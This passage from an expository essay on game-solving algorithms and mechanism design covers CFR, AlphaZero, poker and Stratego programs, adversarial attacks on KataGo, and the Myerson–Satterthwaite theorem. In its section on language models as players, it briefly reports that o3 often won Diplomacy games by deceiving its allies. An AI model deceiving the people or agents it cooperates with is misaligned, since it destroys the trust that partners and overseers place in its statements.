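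NP-hardness still influenced the design. Solvers of the time could not compute the best set of stations to buy out at national scale, so the designers used falling prices. This required only yes-or-no checks but did not guarantee the best set.

The checks were also easier because geography determined most of the interference. The FCC knew the map years in advance, so the team could tune its solver to that map. Broadcasters could refuse offers, but they could not move their transmitters to make the next check harder.

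## How programs play games they cannot solve

Unlike the FCC's solver, a program that plays a board or card game faces an opponent who may steer it into positions it handles badly. Programs now beat the best people at chess, Go, poker and Stratego, yet researchers have solved only a few of the games people play competitively. A program can be far better than any human and still be far from optimal, and researchers cannot measure how far from match results alone.

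### Solved games

A game can be solved at three standard levels. An ultra-weak solution proves who wins with perfect play but gives no usable strategy. For example, the first player can force a win in Hex on large boards, but nobody knows how. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves this result from the start of the game, and a strong solution gives a strategy for every legal position. The solutions of checkers, Othello and one form of poker are all weak.

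*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) describes a search from both ends of the game. The team worked backwards from finished games to compute the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forwards from the start for lines of play that led into this database. Captures are compulsory, so games soon get down to ten pieces. The team had to settle only 19 of about 300 three-move openings. They began computing in 1989, stopped in 1996, and resumed in 2001, when newer computers took a month to repeat the first seven years of work.

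*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) used estimates to choose which results to prove. An existing program estimated the results of almost three million early positions. Takizawa then picked 2,587 whose estimated results, if correct, would together prove that Othello is a draw, and confirmed all of those results. At the reported search speed, this took the equivalent of roughly 1,300 years on one 3 GHz processor core.

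Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the form of poker that has been solved, has two players and fixed bet sizes. Bowling, Burch and colleagues first announced a solution in 2015 and describe it in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017).

| Game | Size | Computation | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ positions | About 10¹⁴ positions searched, plus the database | Draw |
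| Heads-up limit hold'em | 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points | 900 core-years | Dealer wins about 0.09 big blinds per hand |
| Othello | About 10²⁸ positions | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions searched | Draw |

The poker solution is approximate. Its exploitability, the average amount it would lose to the most damaging opponent, is just under a thousandth of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Bowling and colleagues imagine that opponent playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After all of those hands, about 61 million, the program would still have at least a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead through luck.

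The Othello proof examined less than a billionth of the game's positions, but the poker computation had to go through the whole game. How often a player should bluff with a weak hand depends on how that player bets strong hands, so a solver cannot work out how to play one hand without considering the others.

None of these solutions promises the largest possible win. Takizawa's program never loses, but it may fail to punish an opponent's blunder.

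### Regret matching

The poker solution came from a method in which a program plays against itself and adjusts its play based on its regrets. The method is based on regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. After each round, a player calculates its regret for each alternative move, which is how much better that move would have done against the opponent's actual move. In the next round, the player chooses each move with a probability proportional to its total regret so far and ignores moves whose total is negative.

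*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round. The first two rounds below are from the paper, and the third continues the example. Each triple lists rock, paper and scissors in that order.

| Round | Player's move | Opponent's move | New regrets | Total regrets | Next mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
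| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In the first round, the player plays rock against paper and loses a dollar. Paper would have drawn, which is a dollar better, and scissors would have won, which is two dollars better. So in the next round the player drops rock and favours scissors.

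After three rounds, the mix happens to be the equilibrium, but it does not stay there. If the player next loses with rock against paper again, the totals become 3, 4 and 5, and the mix shifts to 25%, 33% and 42%. When both players use regret matching, their mixes can keep changing indefinitely while each player's average mix over all rounds settles.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A complete poker strategy specifies one action at every decision point, so the number of possible strategies is enormous. Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with six cards, has only 288 decision points but more than 10⁸⁶ such strategies. No program could keep a separate regret for each one.

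Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, instead keeps a regret for each action at each decision point. Situations that look the same to the player, because they differ only in the opponent's hidden cards, count as a single decision point. The method works like this:

1. Make all actions equally likely at every decision point.
2. At each decision point, compute what each action would earn if both players otherwise kept to their current strategies.
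3. Subtract what the current mix earns there. Multiply the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would bring the game to this point if the player were trying to reach it.
4. Add the result to that action's total regret, and use regret matching to set the next mix.
5. Repeat many times, then average the strategies, giving more weight to rounds in which the player's own strategy was more likely to reach the decision point.

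Kuhn poker is small enough to follow by hand. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king. A player can pass or bet one more chip, and passing after a bet gives up the pot. Suppose the first player holds the queen and passes, and the opponent bets. Calling the bet wins 2 chips against a jack and loses 2 against a king. At the start, the opponent bets equally often with either card, so calling earns 0 on average, while folding loses 1.

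The initial even mix of calling and folding earns −0.5, so calling has a regret of 0.5. The first player holds a queen a third of the time, and the opponent bets half the time after a pass, so the method weights this regret by 1/6 and adds 1/12 to the total for calling. In the next round, the first player always calls with a queen. The opponent then loses 2 instead of 1 by bluffing with a jack against a queen, so the opponent's regrets favour fewer bluffs, which makes calling less attractive.

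For the full game, Bowling and colleagues needed 1,579 passes, which took 200 computers 68.5 days. The numbers would have taken up 262 terabytes, so they compressed them to under 11. They also used a variant, CFR+, that resets negative totals to zero, so the program can play an action again as soon as it becomes useful, even if it has looked bad for a long time.

### Why average play approaches an equilibrium

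With regret matching, a player's total regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and playing four times as many rounds halves its upper bound.

In two-player zero-sum games, this is enough to find an equilibrium. *Learning in games*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Farina, 2024), gives a short proof. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose that A has won an average of 10 cents per round from B, and that average regrets are 2 cents for A and 3 cents for B. A's best fixed strategy would have won 12 cents per round against B's average mix, and B's best fixed strategy would have held A's average mix to 7 cents. So A's average mix wins at least 7 cents per round against any strategy, and B's average mix loses at most 12. If both play their average mixes, neither could gain more than 5 cents per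 round by switching. This limit is the sum of the two regrets, so it shrinks as they do.

The proof relies on one player's winnings being the other's losses, which is not true of the bargaining game between companies A and B. Suppose the companies alternate, with one bargaining hard while the other bargains soft. Each averages 5. Always bargaining soft would have earned either company 4, and always bargaining hard 3.5, so neither has any regret. Each bargains hard half the time. But if they mixed independently at that rate, a quarter of the deals would collapse, each company would average 3.75, and either could raise its average to 4 by always bargaining soft. The average strategies are not an equilibrium, because they leave out the turn-taking that kept both companies from bargaining hard at once.

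Farina shows that in general-sum games, shrinking regrets guarantee only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. This is weaker than a correlated equilibrium, because a player who has already received an instruction might still gain by disobeying it. The guarantee is equally weak for zero-sum games with three or more players, since adding a passive third player can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game.

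### Search with a learned evaluation

In chess and Go, both players see everything, so a program can look ahead from the current position. It cannot follow every line to the end and needs some way of judging the positions where it stops. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, uses a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The search repeats four steps:

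1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising move at each turn until the line reaches a new position.
2. Run the network on the new position to estimate who will win.
3. Use this estimate to update the average value of every move along the line.
4. After hundreds of repetitions, play the move that the search has tried most often.

The program adds a bonus to each move's average value so far and next tries the move with the highest total. The bonus is a constant times the network's probability for the move, times the square root of the total number of tries, divided by one more than the number of tries for that move. The network's probabilities therefore guide the search, but the results of earlier tries can outweigh them. Suppose the search has tried move X 80 times, with an average value of 0.50, and move Y 20 times, with an average of 0.55. The network gives X a probability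 of 0.7 and Y 0.3. If the constant is 1, X scores 0.50 + 0.7 × 10/81 ≈ 0.59 and Y scores 0.55 + 0.3 × 10/21 ≈ 0.69, so the program tries Y next.

During training, AlphaZero plays against itself. The network learns to predict which moves the search will choose and who will win. These predictions improve later searches, which then give the network better examples to learn from. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. In chess, it examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, the program it defeated, examined about 70 million.

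No theorem guarantees that the resulting play is close to optimal. The network learns from positions that come up in self-play, and its estimates may be badly wrong for other positions.

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, by Brown, Sandholm and Amos, describes a further problem that arises when information is hidden, which is that positions no longer have well-defined values. Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors looks one move ahead and evaluates each move by its value in equilibrium. All three moves are worth 0, so the search rates every mix equally and the program might play rock every time, which loses to paper. The value of choosing rock depends on how often the program chooses it. To address this, Brown and colleagues let the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the game wherever the search stops, so the program needs a plan that works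 against all of them.

### Poker and Stratego

No-limit hold'em allows bets of any size, which gives the two-player game about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for the method that solved limit hold'em. In January 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus played 120,000 hands of it against four professionals and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. Libratus first used a form of CFR to solve a simplified game that grouped similar hands and bet sizes. Later in each hand, it solved the rest of the hand again in more detail, while limiting what an opponent could gain from the change. Overnight, it computed responses to bet sizes the professionals had used that were missing from the simplified game.

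Their next program, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. In 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals, it won about 0.05 big blinds per hand. It had learned its basic strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, which would cost about $150 at cloud prices. With six players, the convergence proof does not apply, and even an exact equilibrium strategy would not guarantee against losses. The evidence that Pluribus plays well is therefore its results in the match.

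Stratego was harder than poker because much more of the game is hidden. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, whereas a Texas hold'em player has one of only 1,326 possible hands. DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked online matches in 2022 and reached third place, according to figures quoted in a discussion of *DeepMind on Stratego, an imperfect information game*.

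In 2025, the program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program cost a few thousand dollars to train, about 1/500 of the computing cost of DeepNash. It trained by playing 163 million games against itself, with large changes to its strategy early on and smaller ones later. The team also rewarded the program for staying unpredictable and gradually reduced that reward. When they reduced it too fast, the program often became easy to exploit.

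Before each move, a second network proposes likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos then plays out each candidate move against these arrangements, up to 40 turns ahead. It uses the results to update its move probabilities by one more training step, then picks its move at random according to the new probabilities. This avoids the rock-paper-scissors problem, since the search adjusts a mixed strategy instead of picking a single best move. The whole process took about 1.3 seconds per move.

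Niemeijer had three weeks and a bonus for every win or draw, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. The match therefore tested exploitability better than most matches do, though it was only 20 games against one person.

Similar methods keep needing less computing power. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time war game with hidden information in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

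All these programs need a fast and accurate simulator of the game, as Sokota and colleagues acknowledge. Poker and Stratego have fixed rules, so a computer can simulate millions of games, but nobody has such a simulator for a trade dispute or a war.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is closer to real negotiation because its seven players, each controlling a European power, make private, non-binding agreements and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Self-play alone did not work well in this game. Researchers at Meta found in 2021 that a program trained without human data was strong in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game it learned a style incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. This is an example of the equilibrium selection problem, because the program had learned conventions that its partners did not share.

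Meta's next program, Cicero, therefore combined planning with data from human games. One part predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation. A planning algorithm then looked for moves that would do well against those predictions, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. A language model wrote messages consistent with the planned moves. In 2022, Cicero played 40 anonymous online games with 82 people and scored an average of 25.8%, about twice the human players' 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

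These results are strong, but weaker than those in poker and Stratego. Cicero did not play a match against the world's best players, and its score measures how well it did among a particular group of people. The same strategy might do better or worse with a different group.

### Language models as players

Since 2025, researchers and hobbyists have tested general-purpose language models on the same kinds of games. In an online event in October 2025, nine models played several thousand hands of no-limit hold'em against each other, and OpenAI's o3 won the most. Because the models played only each other, the result is little evidence of how any of them would do against a specialised poker program.

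Later researchers have given language models more help or evaluated their play in more detail. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that language models can play poker at an expert level without additional training or a solver. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) instead gives a model external tools to use while it plays. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) scores every decision a model makes in games with hidden information, which can reveal mistakes even when the model wins by luck.

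The media company Every ran games of Diplomacy between language models in June 2025. The most successful model was again o3, which often won by deceiving its allies. The games do not show whether the same deceptions would work on experienced human players.

In 2025, Elif Akata and colleagues published tests of GPT-4 on games with small payoff tables. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection by the other player. In a coordination game in which each player preferred a different equilibrium, it failed to take turns with a partner who alternated between the two. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these failures may not carry over to the models of late 2026. The tests show that a model can do badly at a game whose equilibria take a minute to compute, and that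 how it approaches the choice can matter more than the difficulty of the calculation.

A language model can also write a solver, run it and follow its output instead of relying on its own judgement. Its play then has the same limits as the solver.

### Solvers designed by AI

Li, Schultz and colleagues used AI to improve the solvers themselves in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best-scoring versions are kept. Starting from CFR+, it searched for changes that reduced exploitability on four small games. The researchers then tested the resulting solver on those four games and 14 others, including versions of poker, liar's dice and Battleship. After 1,000 rounds, the new solver had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games and was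 in the top three on all of them.

Three changes accounted for most of the improvement. The new algorithm leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average, discards negative regrets almost immediately, and predicts how regrets will change next. The other changes helped mainly on the four training games. Compared with the full algorithm, a simplified version with only the three main changes was typically about six times as exploitable on the training games but about a quarter less exploitable on the other games.

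*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to search. On two small poker games, the evolved search reached a lower exploitability with 50 or 100 simulations than a standard method with 1,000. But its lowest exploitability in Leduc hold'em was still about 0.9, whereas an equilibrium has 0. Adding an evolved component for guessing hidden information raised that figure to about 1.2.

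AI can already speed up equilibrium finding, at least in games small enough for a computer to check the result exactly. The faster methods still have to go through the game, and they do not extend the two-player zero-sum guarantee to other games.

### Superhuman but exploitable

Heads-up limit hold'em is unusual because researchers can compute the exact exploitability of programs that play it. Bowling and colleagues did this for several older programs and had them play against Cepheus, the program that uses the team's near-perfect solution. The table gives average losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

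| Program | Loss to its best-suited opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008 and lost little even to Cepheus, but the right opponent could have won more than ten times as much from it as Cepheus did. Hyperborean 2009 did better than its predecessor against Cepheus but was much more exploitable. A match gives only a lower bound on a program's exploitability, because a different opponent might win more.

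In no-limit hold'em, measuring a program's weaknesses exactly is impractical, but an opponent tailored to the program can still reveal some of them. In 2017, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling found that several leading programs lost more to a fairly simple opponent of this kind than they would have lost by folding every hand.

The best-known example comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Each adversary plays thousands of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns which moves win. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. One adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it does not play Go well in general.

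In the most effective attack, known as the cyclic attack, the adversary lets KataGo surround a group of its stones and then gradually encircles the ring KataGo has formed. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program in 2023 without computer help during play.

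Go is a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information, so an unexploitable strategy exists. KataGo had not found it despite playing millions of games against versions of itself. Those opponents shared its weakness and had little reason to build such rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences. They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, trained it against a series of new adversaries, and replaced its neural network with a different type. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary trained specifically against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again cyclic.

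These defeats count against the idea that a very strong program must be close to optimal. They also give some reason to expect undiscovered weaknesses in other superhuman programs, though not necessarily in all of them or as large as KataGo's. Failing to find an attack is weak evidence of safety unless someone has searched hard, since KataGo looked unbeatable until researchers trained a program to beat it.

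How much this matters outside board games depends on whether opponents can practise against the AI. An adversary needs many games against its target or a copy of it, but a country facing an AI-designed military plan may get only one attempt. A company that negotiates through a widely available AI model is more exposed, because its rivals can practise against the same model as often as they like. Keeping a model secret may not be enough to protect it, because Wang and colleagues' attack also beat other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never trained against.

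## Private information and unknown payoffs

The rules of Go and poker fix every payoff, so both players' goals are known exactly. In a negotiation, the payoffs depend on facts such as how much a buyer wants a house or how long a union could sustain a strike. Often the only people who know these facts would gain by misreporting them, yet the third premise of the argument is that an AI could obtain them.

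### The incentive to misreport

Game theorists call a player's private information the player's type. In the simplest cases, a type is a single number, such as the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. Suppose one person owns an object and another may want to buy it. Each person's value for the object is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other's, and each knows only their own. A trade is worthwhile whenever the buyer's value is higher, and the gain is the difference between the two values.

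The two people ask a trusted AI to mediate. It asks each for their value, arranges a sale if the buyer's number is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two numbers. If both are honest, they never miss a worthwhile trade. But a buyer with a value of 0.80 who expects the seller to be honest can gain more by reporting a lower value. An honest report has an expected gain of 0.16. Reporting 0.53 cuts the chance of a sale from 80% to 53%, but it also lowers the price, and the expected gain rises to 0.21. The seller has a similar reason to exaggerate.

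Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game. The buyer reports 1/12 plus two-thirds of their value, and the seller reports 1/4 plus two-thirds of theirs. A buyer with a value of 0.80 reports about 0.62, and a seller with a value of 0.60 reports 0.65. They make no deal, although both would gain from a price of 0.70. In this equilibrium, a sale happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

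### The revelation principle

An AI could try to design better rules, with several rounds of offers, deadlines, deposits or penalties. The revelation principle makes it possible to study all such rules at once. It states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible mechanism that only asks for everyone's type and produces the same outcomes. A mechanism is incentive compatible if nobody gains by lying about their type while the others are honest.

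For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both people for their values in confidence, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and impose the result. Neither person would gain by lying to the mediator, because that would amount to playing a different strategy in the original game, and in equilibrium no other strategy does better.

The honest version of the split-the-difference game arranges a sale only if the buyer's reported value, b, exceeds the seller's, s, by at least 1/4. The price is (b + s + 1/2)/3. The buyer no longer needs to understate their value because the rules already include that adjustment, so the same trades fail as before.

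### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, used the revelation principle to prove that no mechanism can secure every worthwhile trade under these conditions:

- One seller and one buyer bargain over one indivisible object.
- Their values are independent, and each value could lie anywhere in a known range. The two ranges overlap.
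- Both are indifferent to risk and value money at a constant rate.
- Either can refuse to take part after learning their own value.
- Nobody else contributes money.

In the example with values from 0 to 1, a buyer who values the object at 0.81 could imitate one who values it at 0.80. The first buyer would then have the same chance of getting the object for the same expected payment, but would value it 0.01 more. To remove the incentive to imitate, the mechanism must leave the first buyer better off than the second by at least 0.01 times the second buyer's chance of getting it.

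If every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with value v trades with probability v. Integrating this probability from 0 to v shows that the buyer's expected gain must be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By symmetry, the seller's average gain must also be at least 1/6. Together they must gain at least 1/3, but the trades create only 1/6, so the mechanism would need outside money to cover the difference.

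Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out the best feasible mechanism. In this example, it produces trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, the same result as the split-the-difference game.

| Arrangement | When a sale happens | Expected gains | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values known | Buyer's value is higher | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best feasible mechanism | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
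| Fixed price of 1/2 | Seller's value is below 1/2 and buyer's is above | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

The best mechanism misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains, so it loses only 16% of the total value. A fixed price does almost as well, and nobody can gain by lying about their value because the price does not depend on what they say. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In this example, even an AI that designed the perfect mechanism could add only an eighth to the gains from a fixed price. If a company ran the AI as a profit-maximising broker, only half of the possible gains would be realised, and the company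 would keep 50% of those.

More computing power would not help here, because the mediator only has to compare two numbers, and the proof covers every equilibrium of every bargaining game, however long the participants think. Smarter traders would not help either, because the theorem already assumes that they reason perfectly. Two traders who both told the truth would get the full 1/6.

The theorem has exceptions. In one from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 secures every worthwhile trade. If there is even a small chance of any value in between, fully efficient trade becomes impossible again, though the loss may be tiny. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that people value money at a constant rate and find that efficient trade is then usually possible if people's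 preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, finds that when each party owns one of two different assets, efficient trade is possible only if the assets are complements, meaning that they are worth more together than apart.

So the theorem proves that some loss is unavoidable in a common kind of bargain, but not that the loss is large. It applies to a house sale, and similar reasoning applies to wage disputes and talks between states to avert war.

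### When honest people have too much to report

Communication would remain a problem even if everyone were honest. In a combinatorial auction with 40 items, a bidder could have a different value for each of more than a trillion bundles. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that any procedure that always finds the best division of the items between two such bidders must convey at least as much information as one bidder's complete list of values.

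Their proof uses pairs of bidders for whom every division is equally good. Whatever values the first bidder has, the second values each bundle at exactly what the first would lose by giving it up. Suppose two different pairs of this kind had identical conversations with the auctioneer. If the pairs swapped partners, all four bidders would still give the same answers, so the auctioneer would choose the same division for both new pairs. But the new pairs rank the divisions in opposite orders, so the best division for one is the worst for the other. Each possible list of values therefore requires a different conversation, and there are too many lists for all the conversations to be short.

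Accepting less than the maximum total value reduces the required communication surprisingly little. Selling all the items as one lot to the higher of two bidders always achieves at least half of the maximum. Nisan and Segal give a minimum number of bits that the bidders must send to guarantee any more than half. They calculate that with 40 items, sending that many bits would take 164 years of continuous typing. The table extends their calculation to other numbers of items and to a fast data link.

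| Items | Minimum number of bits | Time to type | Time at a billion bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 184,756 | About 2 hours | Under a millisecond |
| 40 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 164 years | About 2 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 140 million years | Almost 4 years |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 10²⁰ years | 3 trillion years |

AIs that exchange data directly could therefore handle more items than people can, but each extra item roughly doubles the work. This limit would hold even if P equalled NP, because it comes from counting the conversations that a procedure must distinguish. Nisan and Segal also consider it the tighter limit in practice, because software could already find optimal allocations for hundreds of items once it had the bids.

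The bound assumes that a bidder's values could follow almost any pattern. If the items are substitutes in a certain technical sense, one price per item is enough to find the best allocation. If the items are identical, the number of bits needed to find a nearly perfect allocation grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Nisan and Segal conclude that the only hope of avoiding enormous communication is to know in advance what kinds of preferences bidders are likely to have. They also prove that even this does not help for some probability distributions, though they do not claim those distributions are realistic.

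### Reaching an equilibrium without sharing payoffs

A similar limit is the earlier bound on how many bits two players must exchange to find an approximate equilibrium when each knows only their own payoffs. In *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) also proved that for n players with two actions each, the number of bits they must exchange grows exponentially with n, even if a small fraction of the players are allowed to end up far from their best response.

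Babichenko and Rubinstein's proof follows the same steps as the one by Daskalakis and colleagues. It turns a network of paths into a continuous function, then turns the function into a game whose equilibria can be used to find the ends of paths. But Babichenko and Rubinstein also divide the information about each junction between two people. One holds long tables of possible answers, and the other knows which entries to read, so neither can follow a path alone. In the two-player game, the first player earns more by choosing a point close to the second player's, and the second earns more by choosing the point to which the function moves the first player's point.

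This bound does not depend on any unproved conjecture either. It also means that if players learn by adjusting to each other's past moves, without knowing each other's payoffs, no learning method, including any an AI might invent, can guarantee that they reach an approximate equilibrium in fewer than exponentially many rounds.

The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to. A two-player game with 1,000 actions each has a million payoffs per player, and each player could send these to a mediator in a small file. For games with many players, the theorem describes how communication grows as the number of players becomes large, but it gives no useful figure for a game with, say, 50 players. Babichenko and Rubinstein also note that the players can find a correlated equilibrium with communication that grows only polynomially with the number of players.

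### Hayek's argument

The best-known argument that no central planner could gather the necessary information predates these theorems. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepts that finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic if a planner had all the relevant facts. But he argues that the knowledge society needs "never exists in concentrated or integrated form".

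Much private information consists of temporary local facts, such as an idle machine, a surplus stock or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Official statistics leave these facts out because they lump together things that differ in place or quality. The people on the spot know them and can act on them quickly, but they also need to know how their decisions fit with everyone else's. Hayek argues that they can learn this from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users economise, without needing to know whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for tin.

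An AI that solved the logical problem perfectly would not answer Hayek's argument, because he allows that a single mind with all the information could conceivably find the solution that prices bring about. His claim is empirical rather than a theorem, and an AI with access to shipping schedules, stock records and factory sensors would answer some of it, because it could collect many facts that no planner could have collected in 1945. Other knowledge would be harder to collect. Estate agents, for example, look for unusual opportunities because they profit from them, and they might stop looking if they had to hand each one to a planner.

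Nisan and Segal prove that any procedure that finds an efficient allocation must also discover prices that support it. This result favors Hayek's argument for prices, but only in part. Hayek admired prices because they convey so much in so few numbers, but a combinatorial auction may need a separate price for every bundle and every bidder, so prices no longer save much communication.

### Inferring values from data

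An AI may not need to ask people what they want if it can work it out from their purchases, messages and past offers. If the data showed that the buyer's value was between 0.6 and 0.8 and the seller's between 0.2 and 0.4, both would accept any price from 0.4 to 0.6, so they would always trade. If both values were equally likely to be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, the best mechanism would still lose 16% of the possible gains, but those gains would be only a tenth as large as in the original example.

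The AI needs data that people have not manipulated. Once buyers know that a seller's AI is studying them, they have a reason to seem less interested. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) calls it an important open challenge to understand how preference-learning methods perform when people misreport for personal gain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that as AI systems grow more capable, incentives to keep information private will probably become a more important limit relative to constraints on how much the systems can communicate.

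The outcome also depends on who has the AI. If only the seller can infer the buyer's value, the seller can charge just below it. Every worthwhile trade then happens, but the buyer gains almost nothing.

### Checking reports against each other

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes the values are independent. When private information is correlated, a mechanism can test each person's report against the others'. Suppose two companies bid for drilling rights and each has privately tested the site. Each test is equally likely to come out good or bad, and the two tests agree 80% of the time. The seller asks both companies for their results and adds a side bet, in which each company wins $1 million if the reports match and loses $4 million if they don't.

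If the other company is honest, an honest company breaks even on average, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. A company that lies gets a match only 20% of the time and loses $3 million on average. The seller can make any lie unprofitable by raising the stakes, and on average it pays nothing for honesty.

*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) shows exactly when a seller can use such information to earn as much as if the seller knew what every bidder was willing to pay. *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (McAfee and Reny, 1992) extends this to a large class of mechanisms and shows that bargaining between two people can be efficient if the correlation meets certain conditions.

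These results remove the obstacle completely on paper, but they need several strong assumptions:

- **The designer knows the probabilities.** If the tests in the example agree only 75% of the time, an honest company loses $250,000 on average and may refuse to bid.
- **The bidders can bear large losses.** If the tests agree 51% of the time, the seller needs a bet that wins $73.5 million or loses $76.5 million to impose the same $3 million penalty for lying. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof that full extraction fails if bidders are risk averse or have limited liability.
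- **Somebody has to take the other side of the bets.** Kosenok and Severinov (2004), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, point out that if one participant received another's losses, it might lie to make the other look dishonest. They show that a mechanism can usually avoid this without an outsider if there are at least three participants.
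- **People's expectations about others reveal their own values.** If two kinds of bidder expect the same of their rivals but value the object differently, no bet on the rivals' reports can tell them apart. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that whether this condition normally holds depends on which family of probability distributions one assumes.

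A superintelligent AI would help most with the first requirement, since it could estimate the probabilities better than people can. It would do little to make bidders richer or less afraid of losses.

### Subsidies and larger markets

An outsider could also pay for honesty directly. The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges or pays each participant according to how their participation affects everyone else. In the example with values from 0 to 1, the buyer pays the seller's reported value, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so both do best by being honest, and every worthwhile trade happens.

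The outsider has to cover the difference between the two prices, which averages 1/6, or about 0.167, per pair. The subsidy increases the gains from trade by only about 0.026 over the best mechanism that needs no subsidy. The rest of the money is a transfer to the traders. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

People can also avoid the problem by agreeing on the rules before anyone learns their own value. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed mechanisms that are efficient without outside money, but some people who already know their values would expect to lose by taking part. Two companies could still agree to such rules at the start of a long supply contract, provided they couldn't back out later.

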